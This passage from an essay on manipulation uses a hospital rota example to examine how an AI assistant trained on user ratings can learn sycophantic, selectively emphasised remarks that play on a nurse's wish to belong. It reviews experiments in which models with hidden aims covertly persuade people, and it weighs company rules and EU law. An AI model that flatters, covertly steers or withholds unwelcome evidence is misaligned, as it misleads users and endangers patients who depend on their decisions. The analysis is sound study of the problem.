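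Paul can still have good reason to mention those nurses. If one of them notices a problem with the drug charts, Dana ought to hear about it, even if she will listen more closely because of who noticed. Similarly, once the surgeon has read about survival and death rates, she can't stop knowing that her wording will influence the patient, but she can give both figures and check that he has understood them. Paul can tell Dana what the nurses' reasons were and which of their colleagues still disagree.

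Paul might also say nothing more and let Dana go on believing what suits him. That would be wrong, though it would be odd to call it manipulation, since he would not be influencing her any further. Someone who mistakenly gives a traveller bad directions ought to call after him on realising it. Paul has even more reason to speak up, because he stands to gain from Dana's mistake and patients could suffer from it.

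He should be tactful, since he has only a colleague's word for why Dana changed her mind. Telling her that she did it to be popular would be insulting and might be false. He can leave out her motives, say that he was only passing on what he had heard, and ask her to go through the error counts with someone who has no stake in the rota.

After that, the clearest sign of his intentions will be how he handles unwelcome news. If one of the admired nurses turns against the rota, Paul in version 4 would tell Dana as readily as he told her that they had all come to support it.

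## AI systems that can work on people's stakes

Suppose the hospital has given its staff an AI assistant that can read the ward's message board, and Dana asks it, instead of Paul, whether the new rota is as safe as the old one. The assistant replies with Paul's words from version 3: the nurses people look up to have all come round to the rota. This is true. Nobody at the hospital, or at the company that built the assistant, chose those words or wanted them to play on Dana's wish to belong. The company trained the assistant on users' ratings, and replies like this one earned good ratings.

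In this sixth version, the remark may mislead Dana as badly as Paul's calculated hint, but there is no schemer for her to resent. Susser and colleagues would deny that anyone has manipulated her, because they think manipulation requires intention. Klenk, and Pepp and her colleagues, could call the remark manipulative if its effect on people helps explain why the assistant makes it. So it matters whether training can lead an assistant to make a remark because of its effect on people.

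### How ratings could select Paul's remark

A language model first learns to imitate human writing. As Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, point out, that writing includes novels and other texts in which people manipulate each other. A model may therefore be able to produce a remark like Paul's before anyone has rated it. Companies then often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains the model towards replies that people approve of. This could turn an occasional remark into a habit:

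1. The model drafts two replies to a nurse who has doubts about a rota. One sets out some worrying error counts, and the other mentions the nurses people look up to.
2. The nurse picks the reply she prefers. She does this at once, before she could find out whether the rota is safe, and the reply about the nurses spares her a quarrel with her friends.
3. The company uses many such choices to build a reward model, a program that predicts which replies people will prefer. The reward model captures the fact that people like to hear about admired colleagues, but not why they like it.
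4. The company adjusts the assistant so that it gives high-scoring replies more often.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose people choose the reply about the nurses 60% of the time. In the usual statistical model of such choices, its score is then higher by the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40) ≈ 0.405. A standard form of the training multiplies the odds of the assistant giving that reply, and not the other, by:

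e^(difference in score / β)

β controls how closely the assistant must stick to its earlier habits. If β is 0.1, the odds are multiplied by about 58, so an assistant that used to mention the admired nurses in 5% of these conversations would now do so in about 75%. The figures are invented, and real training is messier, but nobody in the example had to intend the result or notice it.

Training for engagement, such as how often users return, could have a similar effect, since Dana may well go back to an assistant that makes her feel she is in good company. Carroll and colleagues think the risk grows when a company trains a system on results over a long period. A single recommendation can't get anyone addicted to a video site, but a system that learns from weeks of use has time to change a person gradually.

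A little direct evidence suggests that ratings could favour hidden influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) took 437 opening messages from users' conversations with a chatbot that had been instructed to argue covertly for a policy. They generated new replies to the same messages under instructions to argue openly, then scored both sets of replies with a publicly available reward model. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. This may be only because they stuck to what the user had asked about, but a company that trained its chatbot on these scores would still push it away from open argument.

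### Whether the assistant intends anything

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four dimensions: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. The assistant in version 6 had an incentive to mention the admired nurses. But an incentive alone is weak evidence of manipulation, since a system may never discover the rewarded behaviour.

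They say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour will affect some objective. This definition is meant to separate a systematic pattern from a fluke. They add that it implies nothing about whether the system has a mind, and that the designers remain responsible for making the system safe.

The definition is hard to apply. Carroll and colleagues discuss a test that Henry Ashton based on criminal law. Under this test, a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The calculating Paul meets all four conditions. The assistant had alternatives and benefited in training, but it may not be able to observe whether Dana changes her mind, and it is hard to say what a language model foresees.

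They also discuss an idea from Zachary Kenton and colleagues, which is to test whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. We could tell Dana's assistant that she can't stand the nurses everyone else admires. If it keeps mentioning them, the remark is probably just a habit. If it switches to the opinions of a friend she has praised, it is behaving much more like Paul. The switch could still be innocent, because she might also have better reasons to trust the friend's judgement, so we would need to check whether it picks people for their knowledge or for their influence over her.

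Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues suspect that manipulation requires it. They call an influence persuasion if the person knows about it and agrees to it, and coercion if she knows about it and doesn't agree. Under these definitions, an open guilt trip like the one Mike used on Janice isn't manipulation, though most people would call it that. Version 6 raises a different difficulty. The influence is covert, but nobody is hiding it, since neither Dana nor the company knows why the assistant mentioned those nurses.

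To decide whether the remark harmed Dana, we have to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. If the assistant would have shown her the bad error report, the remark probably left her worse informed. If she would have asked Paul, it may have made no difference. Carroll and colleagues regard the choice of comparison as partly a value judgement, and a very contentious one in politics.

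### Experiments with hidden aims

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the largest experiment on manipulation by an AI model, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each person gave an opinion about a public policy, an investment or a food supplement. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. In half of these conversations it also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics, and in the other half it had instructions not to deceive anyone.

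The researchers counted eight tactics in the conversations about public policy, including appeals to guilt and pressure to conform. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was told only to achieve a result. The second figure matters more for version 6 because it shows that a model will sometimes use these tactics without being told to, although a person still chose its goal.

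More manipulation didn't reliably change more minds. On public policy, both sets of conversations shifted people's opinions more than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped the model strengthen opinions people already held, but not reverse opposing ones. On supplements, the instructions made reversals more common. The researchers measured changes of mind from any cause, so ordinary argument presumably accounted for some of the persuasion.

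People changed their minds less when the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more when it disparaged other people. These are correlations, and the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. Akbulut and colleagues counted pressure to conform as one of eight tactics and didn't vary it separately, so they tested manipulation in general, not appeals to belonging.

A smaller experiment also suggests that giving a model a hidden aim matters more than telling it which tactics to use. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, studied 233 people making financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to resolve a conflict. People who talked to an AI with a hidden objective shifted towards harmful options, and the objective alone was nearly as effective as explicit psychological strategies. The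 experiment covered biases and emotional weaknesses broadly, so we can't tell from it what a wish for esteem contributed.

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) is the study that comes closest to naming Paul's tactic. Its classification of tactics, PUPPET, includes "prestige transfer" (linking an option with admired people to make it more attractive), warnings that one's peers will disapprove, and appeals to loyalty.

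The researchers had 1,035 people in the United States and Britain ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness or whether to start investing. In some conversations the model had a hidden aim, either harmful, such as making the user emotionally dependent on it, or benign, such as encouraging independence. In others it had none. The researchers also varied whether the model had information about the person's background. On a scale from 0 to 100, people's belief in a related statement changed by 3.3 points on average, with a very wide spread (a standard deviation of about 22). The researchers did not vary the use of prestige or group loyalty, so we can't tell from this study either how well Paul's tactic works.

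The study does show that spotting manipulative language is a poor way to find out whose beliefs have changed. Shen and colleagues applied nine measures from earlier research to the conversations, and eight had no significant relation to the size of the change. The ninth, a simple rating of how persuasive the AI had been, had a correlation of only 0.14. Like the Google DeepMind result, this suggests that a company would struggle to catch version 6 by searching for suspicious phrases, since Paul's remark reads like a piece of news.

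### Covert persuasion, open persuasion and people's defences

In an eight-week study of 3,160 American voters, Velez and colleagues tested whether hiding an influence makes it more powerful. One group used a chatbot instructed to argue quietly against their opinion of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation gave it a natural opening. The rest used the same chatbot without those instructions. At the end, some of this second group had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly argued against their opinion.

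The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion on a question about a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, which could easily have been chance. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader index of three questions, covert argument had a small but statistically significant effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for open argument.

This is partly because the subject seldom came up. Four in ten people in the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned it. But even among those who did hear the covert arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. The covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open group. Even so, people in the covert group were slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it to a friend.

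This is good evidence against the fear that a company could easily change political opinions in secret. It is weaker evidence about Dana's case, because the chatbot gave arguments about a policy and the experiment didn't test appeals to belonging or esteem. Dana also raised the subject of the rota herself, so the assistant didn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. But Paul's remark is a single sentence, and the experiment suggests that passing mentions have little effect.

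Research on persuasion in general has found that AI models are very good at it. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) draws on dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants, and reports that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations. In one of these studies, AI models moved policy opinions about 5 points further than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. Tadepalli describes this study in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), but argues that persuasion on this scale hasn't shown up outside experiments.

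In earlier experiments with over 76,000 people and 19 models, the AI Security Institute found that training and instructing a model to be persuasive increased its persuasiveness more than tailoring its arguments to the individual did. The same changes made the models less accurate. So an AI doesn't seem to need to know a person's attachments to persuade her. But the experiments were about political issues, on which strangers' arguments may sway people more than they would on a hospital ward.

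People also seem to be less guarded when they talk to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and they were more persuaded as a result. Dana might ask Paul, who designed the rota, why he was bringing up those particular nurses, but she may not think to ask a machine the same question.

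Appeals to a person's self-image have been tested less directly. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), 13 AI models held 13,000 conversations with another AI that played the user. Flattering feedback was among the three most common manipulative strategies. This suggests that models are inclined to flatter, but no people took part, so the study doesn't show whether flattery changes what people believe.

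An assistant could also give people a new stake by becoming someone they don't want to disappoint. Gausen (2025) reports in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* that people who used AI companions over time wanted more of their company but enjoyed it less, and that moderately relationship-seeking AI created the strongest attachment. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing belonging, but it measured attachment, not whether people then changed their minds about other things to keep it.

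Earlier experiments on defaults found that telling people about an influence did little to weaken it. Disclosure worked much better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), where 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden aim. Some saw labels on the AI's messages that named its tactics, including social pressure, and explained its aim. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that aim.

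People learned from these labels that their adviser was working against them, whereas a preset option on a form has no obvious hostile aim. They may have learned to recognise the tactics, or they may just have stopped trusting the AI, which they rated as less reliable and less ethical. The result is therefore hard to apply to version 6, where the assistant has no hostile aim to reveal. It could only tell Dana that people tend to like hearing about colleagues they admire, and that this may be why it mentioned them.

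### Where current rules draw the line

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, focuses on the method of influence. Claude should not exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's ability to reason, and should appeal to emotion or self-interest only where this is accurate and relevant. Claude can break this rule without having a bad motive or causing harm. The remark in version 6 is accurate, and the nurses' judgement is relevant to whether the rota is safe. Dana's standing with them isn't relevant, so the remark breaks the rule to the extent that its influence depends on her standing.

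The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. That test would catch the calculating Paul, who has a denial ready, but it could easily miss version 6, because an assistant with a trained habit might sincerely report that it was passing on relevant news. A passage that fits better says people's reliance on Claude should be of a kind they would endorse on reflection. Dana would hardly endorse relying on an assistant that tells her what keeps her comfortable.

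OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, puts more weight on aims. The December 2025 version forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including through psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts or selective emphasis. Taken literally, this rule doesn't cover the sixth version, because the assistant has no agenda about rotas. But it would be odd if selective emphasis were acceptable whenever it served no plan. The Model Spec also has a rule against sycophancy, which probably applies here, since people rated the remark highly because it was what they were glad to hear.

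The European Union's AI Act is law, with fines for this kind of violation of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. Article 5(1)(a) bans an AI system if all of these conditions hold:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The objective *or the effect* is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
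3. This causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

The second condition means that nobody has to intend the distortion. The word "purposefully" in the first condition seems to require intent, but the European Commission interprets it broadly in its guidelines of February 2025. The Commission accepts that a system may learn manipulative techniques without its provider wanting it to, for example through training on human feedback. The guidelines therefore describe almost exactly the process behind version 6.

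The ban would still probably not apply to a single remark to Dana, because one sentence about her colleagues is unlikely to impair her judgement "appreciably". The case would be stronger if the assistant regularly steered nurses away from error reports and they stopped double-checking drug charts as a result. The harm would fall on patients rather than the nurses, but the article also covers harm to other people. Concealment matters less under the article than in Susser and colleagues' definition, since a technique can be manipulative even if the person could have noticed it. Under the guidelines, however, openness about a system's aims is a sign of lawful persuasion.

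Akbulut and colleagues point out that a ban that depends on significant harm is hard to apply before a system's release, when the developer can observe only the model's behaviour. They count manipulation as harmful in itself because it interferes with a person's reasoning, regardless of what the person decides. Their standard is better for testing a product, but legislators have good reason to reserve heavy fines for serious harm. A remark like the assistant's can therefore be something its developer ought to fix even if it falls below the legal threshold.

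### What a developer should do on finding out

Suppose an engineer at the company notices that nurses give higher ratings when the assistant mentions colleagues they admire. Until then, the company was at worst careless. If it keeps training on the same ratings, it now foresees the effect. If it does so because the ratings are good for business, its conduct is close to Paul's in version 3, and it can no longer say that no person chose those words for their effect, because it has chosen to keep them.

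The engineer should first find out whether the assistant is favouring pleasant news. She could run the same conversations twice, once with a message board on which the admired nurses support the rota and once with one on which they oppose it. Suppose the assistant mentions their views 80% of the time when they are in favour, but only 30% of the time when they are against. Everything it says is true, yet its silences are misleading. If the nurses were equally likely to be on either side, the chance that they oppose the rota when the assistant says nothing about them is:

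0.7 / (0.7 + 0.2) ≈ 78%

Dana would take the silence to mean nothing and put the chance at 50%. She can't correct for this because she doesn't know how the assistant selects its news, but the company can measure it.

The company could change what earns the reward. It could ask for ratings a month later, when nurses know how the rota has turned out, or have people who have read the error counts do the rating. This would be better than penalising any mention of admired colleagues, which would deprive Dana of useful evidence and might only teach the assistant a subtler way to please her. In Yue and colleagues' 13,000 conversations, the models never flatly denied established facts, but they often used vagueness and slanted perspectives. The researchers think ordinary safety training had penalised the blunt tactics and left the subtle ones.

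A company could also ask users how they want its assistant to influence them. Carroll and colleagues suggest something similar for social media, where a company could ask people how much time they would *like* to spend on its site next month. They also mention asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. That is less reliable for beliefs, because someone persuaded by a remark will naturally approve of the change.

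After retraining the assistant, the company should check what people believe as well as what the assistant says, because Akbulut and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both found that the second does not always predict the first. It could have some nurses discuss a rota with the assistant and others read only the figures, then see whether the first group judges bad figures more leniently.

The company also has a duty to the people it has already affected, just as Paul should have asked Dana to look at the error counts once he learned that his innocent remark had misled her. The company can't talk to every nurse, but it can tell the hospital that the assistant's answers about staffing may have leaned towards popular opinion, and advise the hospital to review decisions that relied on them. How much effort this deserves depends on what was at stake, and the company doesn't need to notify people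 about a restaurant recommendation that flattered their taste.

### What an assistant may say about a social stake

An assistant should sometimes mention what other people will think. If someone is deciding whether to tell her religious parents that she has lost her faith, advice that ignored how they will react would be useless. Their reaction matters to her decision, but it isn't evidence about whether God exists.

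The same distinction applies to Dana. If she asks whether the rota is safe, the assistant can report the nurses' views with their reasons and any dissent. It might say that four of the five senior nurses who have written about the rota support it, mostly because handovers are quicker, that none of them mentions medication errors, and that the error counts are in the attached file. This answer keeps everything in Paul's remark that is informative about the rota and leaves out only the description of the nurses as the ones people look up to, which mostly concerns who will approve of her.

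If she asks whether to raise her doubts at the staff meeting, the assistant can openly warn her, as Paul did in version 2, that some colleagues may take it badly. It is better placed to say this than he was, because it didn't design the rota. But it shouldn't use its own approval to sway her by telling her how proud of her it would be.

If the assistant suspects that a stake is keeping a person from looking at the evidence, as loyalty did with Dana in version 5, it could say, "You've mentioned your friends several times. Would it help to look at the figures first?" She can decline, and the suggestion would help her equally whether the figures were good or bad.

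People can also ask to be influenced in this way. Dana might want the assistant to remind her, at the end of a long shift, that the nurses she most admires always check the charts twice. This appeals to her wish to be like them, but she chose it, she knows how it works, and it supports something she already has good reason to do. She couldn't sensibly ask for the same help in *believing* that the rota is safe, because she wants to believe that only if it is true.

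People tend to argue less with a machine than with a person, so an assistant that gives an opinion should raise some of the objections they would have made to a person. After telling Dana that most of the senior nurses support the rota, it can add that the nurses may have influenced one another, and that the ward's message board would look much the same if doubters were keeping quiet.
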